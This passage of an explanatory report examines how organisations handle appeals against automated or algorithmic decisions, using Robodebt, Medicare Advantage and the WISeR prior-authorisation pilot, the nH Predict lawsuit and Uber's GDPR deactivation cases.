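Few people could learn of these rulings because Carney sat in the tribunal's first tier, which heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* describes. Someone who received a debt letter in April 2017 could not find out that the tribunal had rejected the same calculation in March. An appeal to the second tier would have made the case public, but the department did not appeal Carney's 2017 rulings or the similar ones that followed. It accepted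 the result for the person who had won and kept averaging other recipients' income.

The Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. Holmes found that in the 114 cases the tribunal had not considered the statutory provisions and legal principles that might make averaging unlawful, which was a reason to give those decisions less weight. The department could reasonably have questioned which group of decisions to follow, but the obvious way to settle the disagreement was to appeal.

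Several people in government could have acted on the rulings:

- Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's appeals branch, told the Commission that she had never read the key decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She accepted that failing to appeal amounted to admitting it was correct.
- The chief counsel had a summary of that decision by May 2017, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal. She admitted that she had not set up a system for monitoring the legal issues in tribunal rulings.
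- Renée Leon, the department's new head, asked about another of Carney's decisions in March 2018: "Did we make an error?" The chief counsel told her that it had not.
- The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received draft advice from an outside law firm in August 2018 that this use of averaging was not permissible. It paid the firm's invoice but never had the advice finalised or acted on it.

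The government took a similar approach in court. A recipient named Masterton sued on 4 February 2019, and five days later the department recalculated her debt. Holmes concluded that its strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging. When Deanna Amato sued in June, the government again tried to avoid a ruling. The scheme ended that November.

The department could easily afford to give way in individual cases. If the 431 debts that the tribunal doubted were of average size, cancelling them all would have cost about A$1.8 million, or 0.1% of what the department was claiming. A public ruling against averaging threatened the rest. An organisation in this position can give everyone who appeals a fair outcome and still keep most of the money it has wrongly taken.

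The judge who approved the 2021 settlement thought much of the hardship could have been avoided "had the Commonwealth paid heed to the Tribunal decisions" or taken its disagreement with them to court.

### Does review improve later decisions?

Robodebt may be an unusual case, because many officials had strong reasons to ignore the tribunal. A better test comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges decide veterans' benefits appeals. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft opinions for "quality review". Full-time staff attorneys checked each draft and, if they found a legal error, wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the opinion before issuing it. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that the court above it sent back.

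The attorneys checked a random selection of drafts, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in other respects. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, used this natural experiment to study nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016 and found that quality review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

The Board nonetheless advertised a 94 per cent accuracy rate, which the study found inaccurate. David Ames, who co-wrote the study, had run the Board's quality review office. In Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans* (2019), he describes the rate as "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". He thought the attorneys who produced it could have been working to reduce errors instead. Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, add that the programme gave the Board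 no incentive to improve. A later audit by the GAO, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, found that the Board still had not fully assessed the underlying causes of its common errors.

The experiment is a limited guide to appeals. Staff attorneys reviewed drafts, whereas an appeal starts with an affected party who may bring new evidence or an argument that no insider has considered. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed cases can also miss some learning, because a judge who learns from one memorandum may write better opinions in cases that nobody checks, which would narrow the gap between the two groups. The attorneys were also looking for errors in individual opinions, so the study cannot show what happens when a reviewer can change a rule. It does show that an organisation can check tens of thousands of decisions without getting noticeably better at making them.

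The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), an Australian investigation of how four agencies respond to tribunal cases, gives a more hopeful example. Comcare, which handles workers' compensation claims, had 805 open tribunal cases at the end of 2019. It set targets for resolving them, sent monthly reports to a committee and had its lawyers advise the staff who made the original decisions. By June 2023 the number of open cases had fallen to 397, which Comcare credited to the new strategy. But there was no comparison group, and a backlog can shrink because an agency settles faster, even if its first decisions are no better. One of Comcare's targets was the share of cases with a "successful outcome", which could reward good litigation as easily as good decisions.

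### A duty to act on reversals

Holmes found that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions, identifying the legal principles in them or raising important cases with senior officials. Such a system would have helped but probably would not have been enough. The chief counsel had the case summaries, and Leon had asked for and received one of Carney's rulings, but nobody had a duty to act when appeals exposed a fault in the rule.

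A single reasoned ruling should trigger this duty if the reviewer finds that the rule itself is unlawful, as Carney did in March 2017. Repeated reversals for the same reason should also trigger it, even if no reviewer has criticised the rule directly. A named official would then have a fixed time to change the rule or appeal to a body that can settle the question in public. In the meantime, the organisation would stop applying the rule to other people in the same position. If the rule turned out to be wrong, the organisation would reopen earlier cases, including those of people who never appealed.

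The main risk is that one mistaken reviewer could halt a sound rule. Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, faced 9,068 new tribunal cases in the 11 months to May 2024, and some of the resulting decisions will have been wrong or inconsistent. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that agencies rarely appeal a ruling that depends on one person's facts, even when they disagree with it. Letting such rulings stand is a sensible use of public money, but failing to appeal is much harder to defend when reviewers have rejected the same calculation hundreds of times. A quick appeal would also limit the harm from a mistaken ruling.

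The duty also depends on recording why each decision changed, because a reversal rate alone doesn't distinguish between reasons. If a woman wins because she has found her payslips and a man wins because the tribunal rejects averaging, both decisions count as reversals, but only his ruling directly challenges the rule. Wins like hers still matter, because if nearly everyone who finds their payslips wins, many of the people who cannot find theirs probably owe nothing either.

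Settlements can also hide a pattern. Up to 81 per cent of cases involving Centrelink, the welfare payments service, settled when they reached the tribunal a second time, but the four agencies generally did not keep detailed records of why. The Ombudsman recommended quarterly reports to senior executives on how often the tribunal overturned decisions, how many cases settled or were withdrawn, and which rulings the agency was appealing.

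The same problem can arise with the online shop's agent. Suppose employees overturn nearly every appealed refusal based on the courier's log. If they refund only the customers who complain, the agent will keep refusing others on the same grounds. The shop may be able to fix the rule by editing a line of the agent's instructions, which is far easier than retraining a department's staff, but someone has to notice the pattern and have the authority to make the change.

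### Australia's reforms

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. People affected would have a clear path to review. Departments would explain on their websites, in plain language, that they use automation and how it works, and would make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. A separate body would monitor and audit the systems. An expert with access to the rules could have spotted the flaw in averaging before any recipient appealed.

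The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations that it counted, either outright or in principle. But the Commission had asked it only to "consider" introducing new legislation and setting up the audit body, so accepting these recommendations did not commit it to doing either. The Commission was firmer about appeals. It recommended that the two departments have systems for identifying significant tribunal decisions and bringing them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish first-tier welfare decisions that involve important points of law or policy.

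A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, with new powers to refer and escalate important cases. Much still depends, however, on how the Department of Social Services responds to tribunal decisions. In August, the old tribunal had cast doubt on the department's method for recalculating debts affected by a different practice, income apportionment. The department announced on 23 October that it would follow its own interpretation of the law instead of the tribunal's. This time it disclosed the disagreement, so recipients and their lawyers at least knew there was something to contest. But the Ombudsman had warned that when an agency fails to resolve its disagreements with the tribunal, outcomes may depend on how far each person pursues an appeal.

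## Who appeals a refusal of treatment under Medicare

Few people with Robodebt debts appealed to the tribunal. Appeals are also uncommon in American health insurance, where insurers must report enough data to measure them. In 2024, patients and doctors challenged about one in nine refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers and won four out of five of those challenges.

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and some younger disabled people. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service they provide. In 2024, about 33 million people instead had Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them. The government sets most of that payment in advance, so an insurer generally keeps more money when it covers less care.

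Insurers control spending partly through prior authorisation, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that 99 per cent of Medicare Advantage members need approval for some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Prior authorisation can stop waste. Traditional Medicare saved about $650 million over four years when it began to require approval for regular, non-emergency ambulance trips. But prior authorisation also delays care, and insurers sometimes refuse treatment that patients need.

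### The levels of appeal

Suppose a doctor asks a Medicare Advantage plan to pay for three weeks in a nursing facility after a patient's hip operation. Since January 2026 the plan has had seven days to answer a standard request, down from 14. If it refuses, there are five levels of appeal:

1. The patient or doctor asks the plan to reconsider, within 65 days of the date on the notice. The plan has 30 days to answer, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm the patient. If the dispute is about medical necessity, a physician who took no part in the refusal must decide it.
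2. If the plan stands by its refusal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, who works to the same time limits.
3. The patient can take the case to an administrative law judge within 60 days, if enough money is at stake.
4. The patient then has 60 days to go to the Medicare Appeals Council.
5. The patient has a further 60 days to sue in a federal court, if the sum at stake is large enough.

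A patient already in the nursing facility has much less time to appeal. The plan must give her a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage at least two days before it stops paying, and she has until noon on the day before payment stops to ask an independent reviewer for a fast appeal.

The second level is the most unusual part of this design. A patient who loses at the first level gets an external review without having to ask for it, learn that it exists or meet another deadline. Robodebt recipients had to start a second appeal themselves.

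### How to read an 81 per cent reversal rate

KFF counted 52.8 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024. Insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full and denied the other 4.1 million, or 7.7 per cent. About 73 per cent of the denials were total. The rest were partial, as when an insurer approves 10 therapy sessions out of 14. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of those in whole or in part:

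4.1 million × 0.115 ≈ 470,000 appeals

470,000 × 0.807 ≈ 380,000 reversals

4.1 million − 470,000 ≈ 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed

These reversals happened at the first level, where insurers review their own decisions, so insurers can't blame them on a lenient outside judge. It is tempting to conclude that about 81 per cent of all denials were wrong, which would mean 2.9 million bad decisions among those that nobody appealed. The data don't support this. If everyone had appealed, the share of denials reversed would have been

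R = t × r + (1 − t) × u

where t is the take-up rate, r is the reversal rate among actual appeals, and u is the reversal rate that the unappealed denials would have had. With the 2024 figures, R = 0.093 + 0.885u. Nobody knows u. If every unappealed denial was sound, R is about 9 per cent, and if every one would have fallen on appeal, R is about 98 per cent.

There are good reasons to think u is lower than r. Doctors are more likely to appeal when they have strong evidence and expect to win, and they may let a refusal stand if they half agree with it or if a cheaper treatment will do. But some people with excellent cases are too ill to pursue them. Even if insurers would have reversed only one in ten of the unappealed denials, about 360,000 more people would have won by appealing, nearly as many as did. An insurer could estimate u by having independent clinicians review a random sample of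 unappealed denials.

As in *Mathews*, some reversals may also result from new evidence. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked required documents, and the insurers' data don't separate these cases from misjudgements. Either way, the patient had to wait for care that the insurer eventually approved. If missing documents explain many reversals, insurers could avoid much of the delay by asking for those documents before refusing.

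Appeal and reversal rates also vary a lot between insurers and services. The table uses KFF's figures, which are from 2024 for Medicare Advantage. Those for traditional Medicare are from fiscal 2022, the latest year with comparable appeals data. The last column is the product of the first two.

| | Denials appealed | Appeals reversed | Reversals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
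| Kaiser (Medicare Advantage) | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Traditional Medicare, all services | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| Ambulance transport (traditional) | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Hospital outpatient services (traditional) | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Medical equipment (traditional) | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

If people appealed their strongest cases first, groups with low appeal rates would tend to have high reversal rates. Medical equipment fits that pattern, but Kaiser doesn't. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors and reviewers may settle many disagreements before anyone files an appeal.

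Denial rates can also mislead, because an insurer can lower its rate by requiring approval for routine services that it nearly always approves. In 2024 UnitedHealth and Elevance each issued about 13 denials per 100 members, but UnitedHealth denied 12.8 per cent of requests and Elevance only 4.2 per cent. The rates differ because Elevance received 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth 1.0. Centene received 2.9 requests per member and denied 12.3 per cent of them, or about 36 per 100 members.

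Since 2026, insurers have had to publish which services need approval and what shares of requests they approve, deny and approve after appeal. Some members of Congress also want to penalise insurers that lose too many appeals. An insurer could respond by refusing more carefully, but it could also uphold more of its own bad refusals at the first level of appeal, so regulators would also need to check a sample of upheld refusals.

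### Why most refusals go unappealed

Insurers report how many people appeal but not why the others don't, so KFF's data can only suggest the causes. In traditional Medicare, people appealed ambulance refusals 13 times as often as equipment refusals, although equipment appeals succeeded more than twice as often, so the chance of winning is clearly not the whole explanation. Money is probably one reason. The ambulance programme covers repeated trips, so a single refusal can cost a transport company a series of fares, whereas an equipment supplier may have one sale at stake. The patient's need for care may have little influence on whether anyone appeals.

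Paperwork deters people even before a refusal. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to a clinic for injections in his spine. When he arrived in February 2026, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later for the injection. He didn't make a third trip when the clinic asked him to come back and fill in a form about how he felt.

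To appeal, a patient has to fill in a form and gather records, usually with a letter from her doctor, while she is ill. Like many of Idaho's home-care participants, she may need help. Doctors can appeal for Medicare Advantage patients, which helps those whose clinics have staff for the work.

The share of refusals that patients appealed in Medicare Advantage rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024. KFF does not identify a cause, and the rate changed little between 2023 and 2024. An insurer could test ways to raise it by randomly assigning refused patients to receive its usual notice, a plainer one or a call from a helper, then comparing how many appeal and how many win. Patients do not have to request the independent review at the second level, because the plan forwards every case in which it upholds a refusal.

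Because few refusals are appealed, the appeals process also gives insurers little financial reason to avoid wrong ones. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a treatment that costs $2,000. If such refusals are appealed and reversed at the average 2024 rates, the insurer ends up paying in about 9 per cent of cases, or roughly $190 per refusal on average. It may pay more later if the untreated patient ends up in hospital, and regulators may step in.

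### The lawsuit over nH Predict

According to Becker's (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*), the families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in 2023 over nH Predict, a tool that predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth developed it. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to override physicians and cut off care in nursing facilities. They want to represent other members in a class action.

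Their complaint also alleged that the tool had an error rate of 90 per cent, because reviewers reversed more than 90 per cent of appealed denials, and that only about 0.2 per cent of members appeal. If both figures are right, appeals overturned fewer than 2 in every 1,000 denials and reveal almost nothing about the roughly 998 that nobody appealed. The figures do support the families' other point, that an insurer that expects very few appeals can profit from refusals that would be overturned on appeal.

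Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, says the lawsuit has no merit. A spokesperson said the nH Predict tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff tell families and caregivers what assistance a patient may need, Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Optum said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan.

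Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the families' state-law claims, but he let their claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the case is now mainly about whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, rather than whether the denials were medically right. Companies that deploy agents often describe their decision process in terms of service, and a customer may be able to hold them to that description even where no law requires a human decision.

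In her U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins decided what UnitedHealth must hand over to the families' lawyers. It includes documents on:

- how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions;
- the savings UnitedHealth expected on care after hospital when it bought naviHealth;
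- the pay and performance reviews of staff who recommended coverage decisions;
- the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board.

Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to disclose the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. Participants in Idaho needed the equivalent material because they were challenging the calculation itself. The Minnesota families have to show who made the decisions, so a record of how long a physician spent on a case, or how often physicians departed from the prediction, may be more useful to them than the code.

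Elkins also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the families' account, but UnitedHealth might have tightened its policies at the same time, and a higher denial rate doesn't show whether a person or the tool decided. Partly for this reason, she ordered UnitedHealth to produce policy documents from 2017 onwards, so the lawyers can compare its practices before and after the change.

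No trial is likely before late 2027. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and sets a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. The families' *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (August 2026) opposes a late attempt by UnitedHealth to add a defence based on its premiums. A patient facing discharge within days can't wait for the lawsuit, so the fast appeal remains her only practical remedy.

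### Paying contractors for refusals

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026, when the federal government started a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 13 services, including spinal injections and electrical nerve stimulators. Six technology companies review requests with the help of AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to continue the pilot until the end of 2031.

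The case for the pilot is that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to provide too many. The contractors have the opposite incentive. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out their pay for each refusal of prior authorisation that stands:

P = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × m

B is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area has the service. The discount d is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's ordinary contractors already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The multiplier m depends on the contractor's quality score and is 1, 0.95 or 0.9.

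For a service with a B of $1,000 and a d of 10 per cent, a contractor earns $225 for a refusal if it has a top score and $202.50 if it has the worst score. It earns nothing for an approval. The ordinary contractors that process Medicare claims don't have this incentive, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

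CMS answers this criticism in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician. If the contractor approves the resubmitted request within 120 days, or the patient or doctor later wins an appeal, the contractor loses its payment. The contractor also bears the cost of every resubmission and gets at most one payment per patient for a given service. CMS argues that these rules give the contractor good reason to get the first decision right. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or end a contract.

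Losing payment is a weak deterrent because a contractor that wrongly refuses a request and loses on appeal gets nothing, the same as if it had correctly approved the request. It spends more on reviews but faces no other automatic penalty. If half of its wrong refusals stand, it still earns an average of $112.50 on each in the example above, before costs. The audits and the threat of losing the contract therefore deter wrong refusals much more than appeals do. In a letter described by Healthcare Dive, lawmakers asked CMS when it would release the audits.

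Clinician review is another safeguard that depends on how contractors apply it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues in its account of the pilot that AI recommendations often sway the people who review them. Disputes over Uber's driver deactivations raise the same problem. Contractors can also dismiss a request without medical review, for example because it lacks a valid Medicare number. The contractor earns nothing from a dismissal, but the patient still doesn't have approval.

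### Treatment first, appeal later

A Medicare Advantage patient can appeal as soon as her plan refuses a request. Under WISeR, when prior authorisation is refused, a formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment anyway and submitted a claim, and Medicare has denied it. Medicare denies the claim automatically because of the earlier refusal. The ordinary appeal rights then apply, starting with 120 days to ask the regional contractor for a new decision.

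A doctor may risk not being paid for an injection, but an implanted nerve stimulator costs far more. If she won't take that risk, the patient gets neither the treatment nor an appeal. Counting successful appeals would therefore miss many of the people a wrong refusal harms most. Resubmitting the request is easier and will often be enough when a document is missing, but the case goes back to the company that refused it, which stands to be paid for the refusal.

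Doctors can skip prior authorisation, treat the patient and let the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays, but they run the same risk without knowing the contractor's view in advance. CMS requires contractors to exempt doctors who have submitted at least 10 requests and had at least 90 per cent approved. The exemption saves these doctors paperwork and leaves the contractor with fewer requests to refuse.

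### Late, missing and blank letters

CMS's guide requires a fairly good notice of refusal. The contractor normally has three days to decide, or two if delay could endanger the patient. If it refuses, its letter must explain the decision in detail and say how to resubmit the request, ask for a discussion with a clinician, and reach a formal appeal. The patient also gets a copy of the letter.

Some contractors didn't send such letters. CMS's warnings to four of the six companies became public in October 2026 after EFF sued for the records, and Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes them:

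- On 6 February CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days.
- On 27 February it told Zyter, in Arizona, that it had learned the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.
- On 17 March it told Virtix Health, in Washington, that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete letters. CMS also questioned the company's pattern of denials.
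- Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. CMS demanded a plan to correct this and threatened to withhold payment.

Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog. Zyter, which joined about a month after the others, blamed a rushed start. It said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review, and that it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February. The released records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. CMS had not answered Newsweek's request for comment when Hanson's article appeared.

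Zyter's defence may be accurate, but a sound clinical decision is little use to a patient who never hears about it. An organisation should check that each notice has arrived and gives a reason, and an agent could do this automatically before closing a case.

Other records obtained by EFF include a request that went unanswered for 83 days. Two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. By comparison, traditional Medicare refused 22.9 per cent of prior authorisation requests in fiscal 2024. CMS chose the pilot's services because it suspected waste, so a high refusal rate could be correct, but the released counts are not enough to determine whether it was. CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective plan. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) points out that the order concerned missed deadlines, not the accuracy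 of the company's AI.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Automatic approval would have spared patients wrong refusals, but doctors in Ohio still complained in March about long waits and patients in pain. When an organisation's agent breaks down, approving low-risk requests by default is often better than leaving people without an answer, provided the approvals reach them.

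### Fewer treatments and a fight in Congress

Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states received 15 per cent fewer spinal steroid injections, and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other targeted services studied, than expected from trends elsewhere, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

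The comparison with other states makes it likely that the pilot caused much of the drop. The lead author, Hannah Neprash, said the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also doesn't separate refusals from delays, or from cases in which doctors stopped requesting approval. Nobody can appeal if the doctor never made a request, so even perfect data on refusals and appeals would understate the pilot's effect on patients. Hanson reported on an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, where procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

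GAO examined whether CMS had introduced the pilot lawfully. Federal agencies must send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and CMS had not sent the notice announcing the pilot. Its parent department argued that the notice was only guidance. In May 2026 GAO found that it was a rule, because it made doctors in six states submit to reviews that could change whether Medicare paid them. GAO also found that the notice effectively transferred authority over some claims from the government to the companies. Like the Arkansas ruling on home care, the finding concerned only how the government had adopted the rule, and it did not stop the pilot.

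In June the Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee voted to cut off funding for the WISeR pilot, but that bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. Congress then passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. The law expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to end the pilot through the next spending bill.

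## What counts as human review in Uber's driver deactivations

The companies in the WISeR pilot must have a clinician review every refusal. Uber told Dutch courts that people also reviewed its decisions to remove drivers from its app for fraud. It said software flagged possible fraud, but trained employees made the decision. Much depended on whether this was true, because European law gives people special rights against decisions that software makes alone, and most of those rights don't apply if an employee took a real part.

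### What Article 22 covers

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets out three conditions that must all hold before Article 22 of the GDPR applies:

- an organisation has made a decision about a person;
- the decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict someone's behaviour;
- the decision has legal effects, such as ending a contract, or affects the person to a similarly significant degree, as when software refuses an online credit application.

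Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. European data protection authorities read the article as a ban, so it protects drivers even if they do not object.

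An employee can therefore be involved before or after the decision. If she takes a real part before it, Article 22 does not apply. If the software decides alone under the contract exception, she must be available afterwards to any driver who asks. This gives a company a reason to involve an employee before every decision, however little she does, because the driver has no right to contest under this article if her part counts as real.

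The authorities tried to close that gap in their guidelines, which require human involvement to be more than token. According to Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the Uber cases, the guidelines also require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Many reviews are still more than a rubber stamp but less than a fresh decision. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) wrote in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that Article 22 arguably does not cover a bank employee's refusal of a loan on an AI system's recommendation.

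### The drivers' lawsuits

Abdifatah Abdalla drove for Uber in London until the app detected two attempts to sign in to his account from different places. Uber accused him of sharing the account and closed it. A month later Transport for London revoked his licence to drive private-hire cars, so he could not work for Uber's rivals either. A magistrates' court concluded that "no investigation has taken place" and ordered the regulator to restore the licence.

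Abdalla was one of six drivers, five British and one Dutch, who sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) brought the case with Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* reports that the district court ordered Uber to take the drivers back and pay them just under €99,000 in total. The court issued the judgment by default, without testing any evidence about Uber's reviews, because Uber had not appeared at the hearing in February 2021. Uber said it had only just learned of the case and would contest the judgment.

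In March 2021 the same court had sided with Uber in another deactivation case. Uber said that its software flagged possible fraud to a specialised team, which investigated under internal protocols. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The court accepted Uber's explanation because the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The drivers would have struggled to contest it because only Uber knew what its team had done.

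The court was tougher on Ola, a similar ride-hailing company, in a case decided that month. Ola's software docked drivers' pay for rides it classified as invalid, without any employee taking part. The court ordered Ola to tell drivers the main criteria and how each affected the decision, so that they could check whether the decision was correct and lawful. Gellert and his co-authors knew of no earlier European court that had recognised a right to such information under the GDPR.

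On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on Uber's reviews. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* gives the fullest account. Uber had sent four drivers messages saying it had closed their accounts for fraud and the decision was final, and three of the messages gave no details. Uber again described its software, which applied dozens of rules, and the two employees who checked the results.

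This time the court wanted evidence, but Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and nothing showed that it had contacted three of the four drivers or let them respond. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that the employees worked in Kraków, Poland, and that Uber had not made their qualifications or knowledge clear. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, reports that Uber gave no example or count of drivers the team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

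The court found that Uber had failed to prove its employees had done enough, without finding that they had done nothing. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which holds the records. A deploying organisation in the same position would need to have kept evidence of each review from the start.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible. His claim to information about the software's logic also failed, because the court held that the GDPR grants that information only for solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading because software can have a crucial influence on a decision that a person formally makes, and notes that the Austrian data protection authority took a broader view in 2020. An interview lets a driver answer the accusation, but he also needs to know what the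 software flagged about him.

### What Uber had to disclose

The other three drivers were entitled to learn which factors the software considered and how much weight each carried in general. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets, and Uber feared that fraudsters would use the information to avoid detection. Uber's concern is more serious than the Idaho publisher's concern about lost sales, because a driver who knows the exact threshold for a suspicious detour can stay just below it. The court answered that the companies could disclose part of the information instead of withholding all of it. A driver doesn't need to know the threshold to dispute an accusation that he took needless detours on three specific trips.

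Uber still did not comply. In October 2023 the district court found that it owed two drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Uber had sent the drivers more information about its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed, but nothing meaningful about the automated part. The judge thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model. ADCU was on the drivers' side in the case, but an EU agency's record, Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), gives the same figures.

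In its public response to the 2023 ruling, Uber maintained that its reviews were meaningful and stressed that the case concerned a few British drivers it had removed between 2018 and 2020.

### The €825 million fine

A much larger case was already under way in France. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of drivers, eventually 171 of them. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because of Uber's Amsterdam headquarters, and on 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

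The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that from 2018 to 2022 Uber made fully automated decisions about drivers, in breach of Article 22, and did not tell them enough about those decisions, in breach of Article 13. Uber has since stopped both practices. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that Uber's software suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings.

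The authority based its finding on a "complete absence of human intervention", so the case adds little to the 2023 ruling on how much an employee must do. The case matters because it covers temporary suspensions, which a company may be tempted to automate since it can reverse them. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, objected that drivers suddenly lost their income, and said a person should have looked at these decisions first.

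Uber disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never closed those accounts permanently without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation for any reason. The authority says computers sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. Records naming the person who approved each closure should settle the disagreement.

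Uber also calls the fine disproportionate. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling) reports Uber's figure of 126 European drivers deactivated for low ratings in 2021. That count leaves out other years and other grounds, including suspected fraud. The authority has published no total of its own (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*), so outsiders cannot check whether the number affected was small. The fine depends heavily on Uber's size. It is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent.

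Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. Uber can reasonably argue that some suspensions cannot wait for an employee to review them, for example when a passenger reports an assault. The argument is weaker for an inflated fare, since Uber can usually correct the fare later while the driver keeps working.

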